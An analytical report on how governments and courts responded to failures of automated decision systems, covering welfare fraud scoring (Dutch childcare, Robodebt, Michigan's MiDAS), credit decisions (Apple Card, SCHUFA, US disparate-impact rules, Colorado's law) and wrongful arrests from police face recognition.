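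The strictest rule already in force, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), predates the scandal's political climax. It forbids decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. In October 2024 the data protection authority advised that selecting files for inspection does not count as such a decision, as long as a person makes a meaningful check before anything happens to the citizen. The childcare model's scores also went to a person before any decision was made. Whether a similar system would be lawful today therefore depends on how good that person's check is, and on ordinary discrimination law.

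The authority attached five conditions to its advice. Agencies should test for discrimination beforehand and again at intervals, and the selection may have no legal effects without a human check. It must have no other serious effects on people, and anyone who receives a decision afterwards must be able to find out about the selection. The interior ministry compared these conditions with practice in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), its response to a survey of public agencies. The agencies said an employee always examines a selected file before deciding. But testing for bias was not yet routine, and none of the agencies told citizens in a decision that risk selection had played a part, although some were working on this. The survey was small, and the ministry warned against generalising from it. In May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt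 to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### What the register reveals

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tested the entry for one of the 18 algorithms that an unnamed Dutch city's register listed as in use. The algorithm, Avola, helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. It is a business rule engine, software that applies legal rules people have written out in advance, and the city classes it as high-risk. The researchers asked eight people from the city, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society organisations what they could learn from the entry. Six of them then drew the system and its oversight on large maps.

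The entry usefully listed Avola's data sources, the legal articles it applies and the complaints procedure. It stressed that caseworkers make the final decision, but it could not show their working conditions. One participant from a civil society organisation suggested that caseworkers might be short of time and reluctant to disagree with Avola, because they may have to justify doing so to quality-control staff. For the city's privacy and human rights assessments, the entry recorded only a "yes" to show that each had been carried out, and did not give the results.

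De Troya and colleagues obtained the rights assessment from the city. They found no evidence of a rights violation in it, but also no error rate. Whoever filled in the form had answered a question about the city's measures of error by saying that errors happen but are too marginal to quantify. An ombudsman who received a complaint could not have learned from either document how often Avola gets a case wrong. The study describes how people might lose benefits as a result, not cases in which they did, and eight participants looking at one tool cannot represent 1,450 entries. Still, the assessment lacks an error rate for a system that the city itself considers high-risk.

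The study also cites earlier work suggesting that registers benefit the agencies that fill them in, because staff have to identify what they use and who is responsible for it. That may be the register's main value at present. Filling one in would not have reduced any Dutch parent's debt, but it might have led someone inside the tax authority to ask why nationality was on the list of indicators.

### Robodebt: an unlawful calculation

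Australia's Robodebt scheme matched income records without machine learning. From July 2015, the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel* describes. If the figures differed, the person had to explain the gap, sometimes with years-old payslips, or accept a debt.

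The method fails for anyone whose income varies, as it often does for students and casual workers. Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and correctly reports no income for the next 13 fortnights. Averaging assigns her A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and so creates a debt she does not owe. By November 2019 the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*.

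Heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 did not stop the scheme, which continued for almost three more years, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. The full inquiry came only after the opposition Labor Party won the 2022 election. Unlike its predecessor, the new government had good reason to examine the scheme in public.

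The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) could compel evidence and had a budget of about A$30 million. It heard 115 witnesses and concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Catherine Holmes, the commissioner, had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became government policy. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which the scheme had failed the public. Officials had received legal advice as early as 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful, but they went ahead without asking parliament to change the law.

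That diagnosis shaped the Commission's 57 recommendations. Thirteen come from the chapter on government lawyers, on matters such as training, draft advice and who appoints an agency's chief counsel. Only two come from the chapter on automated decisions, and in both the Commission asks the government only to "consider" a proposal. The first proposal is a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and published algorithms. The second is a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

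The reforms that became law followed the Royal Commission's main diagnosis. The Commission had found that some officials tried to mislead the Ombudsman, and the Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025 requires officials to assist that office. The government also accepted both recommendations on automation, but by September 2026 it had implemented neither, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. In July it had given the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework. On 7 September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would set mandatory rules. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still consulting on its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

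Agencies have meanwhile continued to automate decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a tool that has set funding levels in aged care since November 2025. Human assessors could not override its results, and people had requested 834 internal reviews by the time a Senate inquiry looked into it. A later fix lets staff correct only results that are "clearly incorrect". The article also reports that only 4 of the 23 agencies examined in an official study disclosed that they use automated decisions.

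In August 2026 parliament passed a bill on the national disability insurance scheme amid a dispute over automation (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). As introduced, the bill would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include decisions that call for discretion. The legal researchers Santow and Sacher (2026) found it baffling that a government which had condemned Robodebt would do this with so few safeguards. They put the cost of redressing Robodebt at about A$2 billion. According to Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, the employment department announced in October that it would resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties, which it had begun to suspend more than two years earlier because of legal failures and an error-ridden IT system.

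The government could fairly defend some delay on the grounds that a general framework for automation is much harder to write than a duty to help the Ombudsman, and that a hasty one might stop useful systems that merely apply a legal formula. But it finished a long consultation in early 2025 and has since expanded automation without waiting for the framework.

### Would the EU's definition of AI cover Robodebt?

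Robodebt would match the AI Act's high-risk entry on reclaiming benefits only if it counted as an AI system. It was machine-based, worked largely without human involvement and produced results that changed people's lives. But the Act also requires an AI system to infer, and Robodebt did not, because officials had specified the division by 26 and every step after it. The European Commission's guidelines exclude simple systems that only carry out rules written by people, so Robodebt almost certainly falls outside the Act.

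An Australian lawyer took a similar view in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, noting that the scheme was "not technically an AI system". AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) points out that the algorithm's harms were entirely predictable because it was so simple. A definition based on inference therefore misses some systems whose dangers are easiest to foresee. The Dutch childcare model would meet that definition because it learned from examples. Avola is harder to classify, since the Act can cover software that reasons from encoded legal knowledge but not software that only executes instructions.

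Article 22 of the GDPR looks more promising, because it depends on how an authority makes a decision and not on the type of software. However, Dutch law exempts automated decisions that involve no profiling, meaning no automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. An authority running a Dutch version of Robodebt could claim that exemption by arguing that the system only did arithmetic. The argument might fail, since the exemption requires safeguards, and a court might well treat an estimate of someone's fortnightly income as profiling. Either way, the method would still be unlawful under benefits law if it produced debts that people did not owe, which was the ground on which Australia's scheme ended.

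### Michigan: a narrow remedy

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its fraud detection system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent claimants an online questionnaire when the two differed. Claimants who did not reply often had not seen the message because it sat in an account they no longer used. After about ten days without a reply, the system could record a finding of fraud by itself. According to a federal appeals court's 2019 decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, MiDAS also spread a claimant's earnings over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the money plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could seize their wages and tax refunds.

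The agency later reviewed its decisions. In about 40,000 cases that MiDAS had decided alone, 85% of the fraud findings were wrong. In about 22,600 others, where staff had some involvement, 44% were wrong. That makes roughly 44,000 false findings in a state of ten million people. Relative to population, this is about a quarter of Robodebt's toll, though the individual penalties were often harsher.

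Yet the new law was modest. In late 2016 the state legislature barred the agency from finding intentional fraud solely because a computer had detected a discrepancy. An employee must first examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion. The clause did not apply to other state agencies that automate decisions. In 2017 legislators reduced the penalties. The agency refunded about US$21 million, and a long class action ended in a US$20 million settlement after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could sue for damages under the state constitution.

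The Michigan case differed from the Dutch and Australian ones in several ways. The agency itself, the state's auditors and judges in individual lawsuits looked into MiDAS, but none of them was asked to consider how government in general should automate. The plaintiffs wanted refunds, damages and fair notice, so the courts dealt with those. Michigan had no data protection authority that could investigate on its own initiative, and the case did not centre on nationality or race, which in the Netherlands had brought in both the privacy regulator and Amnesty. The same party held the governorship and both houses of the legislature until 2019, so nobody in power had much to gain from a wide-ranging inquiry. Flint's poisoned water supply also drew much of the attention paid to the state government's failures in those years. Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

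Michigan's narrow diagnosis let legislators act quickly. The resulting clause covers a single programme, but it is binding, and it took effect about three years after MiDAS went into service. Australia's much larger inquiry recommended safeguards for the whole government, but more than three years later none of the general ones on automation are law. How much Michigan's clause protects people is less clear. Even when staff took part in MiDAS decisions, 44% of those decisions were wrong, so a human check will help only if the employee has the time, information and authority to overrule the computer.

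## Credit: what follows when the accusation is not borne out

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the algorithm behind Apple's new credit card discriminated against women. Unlike the accusations behind the welfare scandals, his was not borne out. New York's financial regulator reported sixteen months later that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though some customers could not get an explanation.

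### The complaint and the investigation

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs had launched the Apple Card that August. Apple advertised it, but Goldman decided who got one and how much they could borrow. Hansson and his wife filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own most property in common, yet Goldman offered him a credit limit 20 times hers. A customer service agent could not say why. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that he had ten times his wife's limit although they had no separate accounts or assets, according to PaymentsJournal. As with Twitter's picture cropping, other people could easily repeat the test, because a couple only had to compare the limits shown on their phones. Within days Goldman raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and stopped making new customers wait six months before they could appeal.

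The New York State Department of Financial Services already had the power to enforce fair lending law, so it could start work at once. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and obtained Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They analysed the data with regression, which estimates how one factor, such as sex, relates to an outcome while holding other factors constant. They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Goldman also had to justify its decision on everyone who had complained to the Department of discrimination, and in each case it could point to lawful factors such as income, debts or missed payments.

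Many of the couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms. But lenders look at each person's own credit history, and often only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. Goldman's policy made these differences more visible. Most card companies let a customer add a spouse to an account, but Goldman did not, so spouses had to apply separately and each saw their own limit.

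This is fairly strong evidence against the original charge, but outsiders cannot check it. The Department published no regression results and did not explain how its analysts knew which applicants were women. New York does not have the property rule Hansson mentioned, so the Department's data probably left out his wife.

### Two kinds of discrimination

The finding also depends on what "unlawful discrimination" means. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law from the 1970s, one of the two things regulators have traditionally looked for is disparate treatment, which means that a lender intentionally uses sex, race or another protected characteristic in its decisions. The Department looked for a policy of giving women lower credit limits or judging them by different standards, and found neither.

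Disparate impact means that a neutral rule has worse results for a protected group without adequate justification. Under the usual test, a challenger first shows the unequal results. The lender can then answer that the rule serves a legitimate business need. The rule may still be unlawful if the lender could meet that need about as well with less unequal results.

Suppose a lender gives higher limits to people with a mortgage in their own name, and 60% of male applicants have one but only 40% of female applicants do. The rule does not mention sex. If mortgage history predicts repayment, the lender has a business reason for the rule. Someone challenging it would then need to find another measure, perhaps a record of paying rent, that predicts repayment nearly as well with a smaller gap between men and women.

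A regression that compared women and men with the same mortgage history would show no difference between them, because the mortgage rule causes the entire gap. The result therefore depends on which characteristics the analysts accept as legitimate, and the Department did not publish its list. It acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality". For example, payday lenders often report unpaid loans to credit bureaus but not repaid ones, so borrowing from them can lower a customer's score but not raise it. Women could have received lower Apple Card limits on average without any violation of the law, but the Department did not report whether they did.

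The Department mostly criticised customer service. Goldman was under pressure to launch by a particular date and seemed unprepared for customers who were surprised by its decisions. The Department read the law as requiring lenders to explain only refusals, so Hansson's wife, whom Goldman had accepted, had no right to an explanation. Apple and Goldman later published a general description of how they assess applications. They also started a programme to help rejected applicants improve their credit. More than 70,000 people had joined it by March 2021. The programme was useful, but it did not address low credit limits, which most of the public anger had been about.

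Linda Lacewell, who headed the Department, said lending laws and credit scoring needed "strengthening and modernisation", Finextra reported. But the Department proposed no specific legal change. A finding of discrimination would have given legislators a clear reason to act, but the charge had just failed.

### How a lender explains a machine-learned score

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse action notice with the specific, principal reasons. The lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failing score, as Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular* explains. Identifying the principal reasons is simple with an old-fashioned scorecard, which gives every answer a fixed number of points, but harder with a machine-learned model, because the effect of one factor may depend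 on the others.

A hypothetical lender refuses anyone who scores below 600. A woman scores 540. The lender compares her with a typical applicant who narrowly passed with 610. They differ in two ways: she has used most of the credit available on her cards, and she opened her oldest account only 14 months ago. The lender runs the model on all four combinations of these two factors.

| Card balances | Credit history | Score |
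|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | 610 |
| High | Long | 580 |
| Low | Short | 590 |
| High | Short | 540 |

High balances alone lower the score by 30 points and a short history alone lowers it by 20, but together they lower it by 70. The Shapley value, a common way to divide the extra loss, averages the effect of a factor over every order in which the factors could change. High balances lower the score by 30 points if they change first and by 50 if they change second (the drop from 590 to 540), for an average of 40. The same calculation gives 30 for the short history, and the two averages add up to the full 70 points. The notice should therefore list high balances first and short credit history second.

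Such explanations are less objective than they look. If the lender had compared her with an applicant whose balances were as high as hers, the notice would have listed only her short history. If the lender had accepted her with a $500 limit, it would not have owed her any reasons, on the Department's reading.

### Did the affair lead to the federal guidance?

Some models are so complex that the lender cannot identify its own reasons for refusing credit. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that such lenders must still give specific reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence, as the law firm Cooley (2022) put it. In effect, a lender should not refuse people credit using a model it cannot explain.

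The circular did not change the scope of the rules. It applied an old duty to new technology, and it did not extend that duty to applicants who get a card with a disappointing limit, which was the gap the affair had exposed. The circular is also hard to trace to Hansson, although he had complained about exactly this kind of "black box", because it came two and a half years after the tweets and more than a year after the Department had cleared Goldman.

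A change of leadership is a better explanation. Rohit Chopra had become the bureau's director in October 2021 and regularly warned about black-box credit models, according to Ballard Spahr's *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022). Three weeks before the circular, Chopra promised to focus on "digital redlining and algorithmic bias". The CFPB's press release (2022) connected the circular with the bureau's work on automated home valuations. Chopra also mentioned the growing role of Big Tech firms in finance, and the Apple Card was an obvious example, so the affair may have contributed a little, but most likely it preceded the circular without influencing it.

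The CFPB withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Lenders must still give specific reasons for a refusal, because the Act and Regulation B require them to.

### The 2024 penalties

In October 2024 the CFPB penalised Apple and Goldman over other problems with the card. Apple was supposed to send Goldman the disputes that customers reported through its software, but it failed to forward tens of thousands of them, according to Fox Business' *Apple and Goldman Sachs ordered to pay $89M over Apple Card failures*. Goldman mishandled many of those it did receive. Before it had reasonably investigated, it held some customers liable for charges they said they had not authorised, and it reported disputed amounts to credit bureaus too early. The companies also misled customers about interest-free instalments for Apple devices.

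Goldman agreed to pay $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty, and Apple paid a $25 million penalty. The CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* page records that Goldman's board heard on 16 August 2019 that the dispute system was "not fully ready", four days before the companies launched the card. The New York regulator was therefore right about the rushed launch, although it was investigating a different problem.

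These failures affected hundreds of thousands of users, and the evidence for them was much better than the evidence for sex discrimination. They were also much less vivid, since a lost dispute doesn't make a striking comparison between husband and wife. The bureau needed no new rule, because existing law covered disputes and deceptive marketing. It ended its order against Apple early, in September 2025, and waived any alleged non-compliance, according to the CFPB's *Apple Inc* page.

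### SCHUFA: a wider rule without a scandal

A German borrower whom the courts call OQ got further by challenging a single loan refusal. The lender had relied on negative information from SCHUFA, a private company that scores people's creditworthiness. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

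The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the score itself could be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the same article that limits automated welfare decisions. If SCHUFA's argument that it made no decision had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low, which met that condition. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. People can also demand meaningful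 information about the logic behind it.

The SCHUFA ruling moved a boundary without changing the text of the law. Before it, a scoring company could argue that the law covered only its customers. No public outcry preceded the ruling, and the court did not have to find that SCHUFA's score was wrong or discriminatory. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, so another case might well have raised the same question later.

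Litigation has its own drawbacks. OQ waited more than five years for the ruling, and the German courts then had to apply it to her case. The ruling also leaves room for argument about how strongly a bank must rely on a score for it to apply. The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's duties, including those for credit scoring, a high-risk use.

### US disparate impact rules in late 2026

US federal rules have moved in the opposite direction from the one Lacewell recommended. Regulation B had included disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, according to the consumer group NCLC. The law firm Husch Blackwell (2026) reports that the CFPB proposed the change that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. In April 2026 the CFPB adopted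 the rule as proposed.

Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Act does not provide for the effects test. A lender can still break federal credit law by discriminating intentionally, but under the bureau's reading, unequal results alone are no longer enough to show a violation. Under that reading, the New York regulator's regression could matter to a federal case mainly as evidence of intent. State law may still allow claims based on unequal results.

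Fair housing groups and two companies that test lending models for bias sued in May, arguing that the bureau cannot remove a protection that the Act itself contains. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). It also argues that the Supreme Court may eventually side with the bureau, because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit, filed on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group. The change in the rule followed a change of government and a presidential order, and no vivid failure explains it.

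### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes its replacement to growing concern about overregulation, including federal efforts to override state AI laws. Elon Musk's xAI also challenged the law in court, and a judge suspended its enforcement while legislators worked on a new version. The House passed the new version 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to LawFuel, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026.

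The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops both duties. It leaves discrimination to existing civil rights law and focuses on notices, corrections and human review. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The law covers technology that uses computation on personal data to help make important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs or public benefits. Unlike the EU's definition of AI, this definition does not require the system to infer anything, so a fixed formula written by hand can count.

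The law might have helped Hansson's wife. Its definition of an "adverse outcome" includes terms much worse than similar customers receive, if those terms are likely to materially restrict access to a service. A credit limit one-twentieth of her husband's could qualify, but Goldman would probably argue that the couple's credit histories were not similar. If the limit did qualify, Goldman would have to describe the decision and the technology's role in it within 30 days. She could correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the law requires only where it is "commercially reasonable". California's new rules start on the same day, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only the provision or denial of a service, so a low limit probably falls outside them.

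Colorado's attorney general is still writing the detailed rules. The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, a promise the US Chamber of Commerce considers too vague. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on the Chamber's behalf that companies have at least twelve months after the final rules are published before they must comply. Consumer and privacy groups, including EPIC, want stronger rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, so a customer who is not told why their credit limit is low cannot sue under this law for an explanation.

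## Policing: how bans on face recognition became conditions on its use

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, because face recognition software had matched his driving licence photo to a blurry picture of the thief. Williams's complaint was right, unlike the one about the Apple Card, and the city admitted this within months. Many campaigners blamed the software and wanted police to stop using it, but Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", which suggested keeping the software and supervising detectives better. At least twenty American cities, counties and states have banned police use of face recognition, but Virginia and New Orleans dropped their bans within two years, and many newer rules set conditions instead.

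### From a blurry picture to an arrest

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop. A security camera filmed him from above, in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. Police did nothing for five months and then sent a still from the video for a face recognition search, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, and Williams's other lawyers.

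Face recognition software turns a face into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of photos in a database and lists the most similar photos. The similarity score measures how close two codes are, so a "93% match" does not mean a 93% chance that both pictures show the same person. If the culprit's photo is not in the database, every name on the list is wrong.

The state police's search returned an expired licence photo of Williams. His newer licence photo was also on file, but the software had not returned it as a likely match. The report carried a warning in capital letters that the match was not a positive identification. A detective then put the newer photo in a line-up of six. When he could not get the shop's staff to look at it, he showed it to a security contractor who had only watched the same video. She already knew about the match and was holding a still from the video when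 she chose Williams. The detective did not say in his warrant request that she had not seen the theft in person. A magistrate approved it, and police arrested Williams in front of his wife and two small daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

That is the plaintiff's account, but police officials conceded much of it at a public meeting in July 2020. Detroit settled the case four years later. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the policy the city agreed to follow, which has a rule for nearly every step that went wrong.

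| Step | Williams's case | Detroit's policy in the 2024 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Shoplifting | Only murder, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault and the most serious home invasions |
| Picture | Dark, blurry, face partly hidden | Examiners must reject unsuitable pictures; no searches on video, live or recorded |
| Match | Expired photo, no review by Detroit examiners | A second examiner and a supervisor must agree |
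| Line-up | Viewer had seen only the video; detective in the room | Eyewitnesses only, run by an officer who does not know the suspect; needs other evidence against the suspect first |
| Warrant | Key facts missing | Match report attached; two commanders approve |
| Arrest | Match plus line-up | Match plus line-up is not enough |

Some of the wording closely follows Williams's case. For instance, the match report must now state how many other photos of the person the database holds and when each was taken, which would have alerted the detective that the software had not matched a newer picture.

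Some of these rules came before the arrest. Detroit limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions in September 2019, after the public learned that the police department had been using the software without any policy. The limit did not apply to warrants already issued, so almost four months later officers could still arrest Williams based on a search that they could no longer have requested.

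In July 2020 the police chief said he was convinced that the September policy would have prevented the arrest. But in February 2023 the policy did not prevent Detroit police from arresting Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The real culprit had not been visibly pregnant, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Carjacking was serious enough for the policy to allow a face recognition search, and a witness had picked Woodruff from a line-up. The department blamed how police had handled the line-up and changed its procedures, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. Woodruff's arrest therefore probably contributed at least as much to the strict line-up rules as Williams's did.

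The settlement made the rules harder to undo. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and promised not to weaken the new protections for four years, a promise that a federal judge can enforce until June 2028. The city also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls any police use of the technology "deeply problematic" but rates these conditions the best in the country. Williams welcomed the conditions but, according to CBS News' *Detroit will pay $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, told reporters that he would prefer police "not use it at all".

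### What caused the moratoria of 2020

Williams's arrest did not start the wave of bans and moratoria in 2020, which was under way before the public first heard of him on 24 June. IBM said on 8 June that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its software two days later, and Microsoft followed the day after that.

The murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer on 25 May explains the timing much better. Face recognition had nothing to do with Floyd's death, but the protests put racism in policing on the agenda, and IBM announced its decision in a letter to Congress about racial justice. Campaigners already had a case against the technology. In May 2019, San Francisco had banned city agencies from using it, and several other cities had followed.

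They also had research to cite. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial products that guessed whether a face was male or female. The products made errors on up to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from finding a person in a database, but the result made racial bias in face analysis easy to understand. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) found that many organisations referred to *Gender Shades* when they adopted moratoria.

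Boston's city council voted for a ban the day Williams's story came out. The ban's sponsor had argued that the technology was racially biased and discouraged people from exercising their civil liberties, and the police commissioner did not oppose the ban. The story may have helped the ban pass, and it probably helped more in the cities that acted later. The companies' moratoria had less practical effect than their publicity suggested. Detroit and the Michigan State Police used a system from DataWorks, a smaller company that had not announced a pause.

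### How often the software is wrong

In December 2019 the US standards institute, NIST, reported that false matches by face recognition software were often 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others. By region, they were most common for West and East Africans and East Asians, and least common for Eastern Europeans. The gap varied greatly between products. The test used reasonably good photos, so it could not show how the software performs on a dark still from a shop camera.

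Test results published in December 2025 cover the software that UK police used to search custody photos. The National Physical Laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a match. At one setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

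A stricter setting reduces these errors but also hides some correct matches. Police chiefs ordered one in 2024, then reversed the decision after forces complained that the share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office has since bought different software, which it said could run without significant differences between groups.

Even very accurate software finds lookalikes in a big enough database. Florida's shared police system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If the software wrongly accepted one stranger's photo in a million, a search would return about 38 wrong photos. Live face recognition compares passers-by with a much shorter watchlist, so it can have a low error rate. London's Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Eight of the ten involved Black people, so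 the racial gap may persist even when errors are rare.

### Virginia and New Orleans change their minds

A 2021 Virginia law barred local police from using face recognition without specific permission from the legislature. A year later, legislators replaced it with a list of permitted uses. The software must find the right person at least 98% of the time in a NIST test and perform about equally well across demographic groups. The 98% figure has little to do with wrongful arrests, because it measures how often the software finds people who are in the database. In Williams's case, the software returned a match when it should have returned none.

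Virginia also forbids police to use a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause, meaning enough evidence to reasonably believe that the person committed the crime. This could backfire, because a judge who sees only the line-up result may not learn that software chose the suspect. Detroit's requirement to attach the match report gives the judge a better chance of noticing a weak case.

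New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022, after murders had risen sharply. No breakthrough in accuracy preceded the reversal. Police had wanted the tool all along, and Johnson and colleagues report that police unions and conservative groups spent money on lobbying against bans. Their case was better received once crime had replaced police racism as the more urgent subject.

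The new conditions in New Orleans allowed searches for suspects in particular crimes, but *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that a private camera network had been sending officers live alerts about wanted people for about two years. The police superintendent had paused the alerts the month before.

Most of the other bans seem to have survived, although they have stopped spreading quickly. The ACLU's 2023 complaint listed at least 20 jurisdictions with bans. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) gives the same number and the same examples, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, though its lawyers may have reused the earlier count. The 2026 complaint also lists Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana as states that restrict police use without banning it. There is no general federal law on face recognition. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones,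 2026) proposes regulating it through special warrants.

Britain placed conditions on police use of face recognition without first trying a ban. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. Police forces then wrote tighter policies and kept using the technology. Britain still had no law specifically governing it when the government opened a consultation on one in December 2025. The following month the government announced plans to increase the number of live face recognition vans from 10 to 50.

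### When the second piece of evidence repeats the first

The most common condition in American policies is that a match may not be the sole basis for an arrest. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), for example, says that face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause". The rule does not specify how much other evidence police need, or whether it must be independent of the match.

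Jacksonville Beach, Florida, had such a rule when one of its officers investigated a man who had tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in November 2023. Software returned what a sheriff's sergeant called a "93% match" to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. The restaurant's manager, who had not seen the whole incident, picked Dillon from a line-up and said she was completely sure. She had described the culprit as a regular customer. Licence plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county, and he had told the officer by phone that he had never visited the city. According to the complaint, the warrant application mentioned none of this. It did cite the match and the line-up, so it appeared to offer two pieces of evidence. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024.

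The second was worth very little. Police usually fill a line-up with people who resemble the suspect. But if software picked an innocent suspect because they resembled the culprit, that person will often look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up.

Suppose, using invented figures, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent suspect of roughly the right description 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the innocent suspect is instead the closest lookalike a face recognition search found among millions of photos, witnesses might pick that person 50% of the time. A pick would then multiply the odds by only 1.2, even if the witness is honest and certain.

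The same thing happened to Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had him brought to Florida over a car theft and held him for nearly three months, until prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Time sheets showed that he had been at work in North Carolina. According to the news site Common Dreams, the sheriff's office objected to the phrase "police AI misidentification", saying that the victim had picked Richardson from a line-up. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported another wrongful arrest by the same office.

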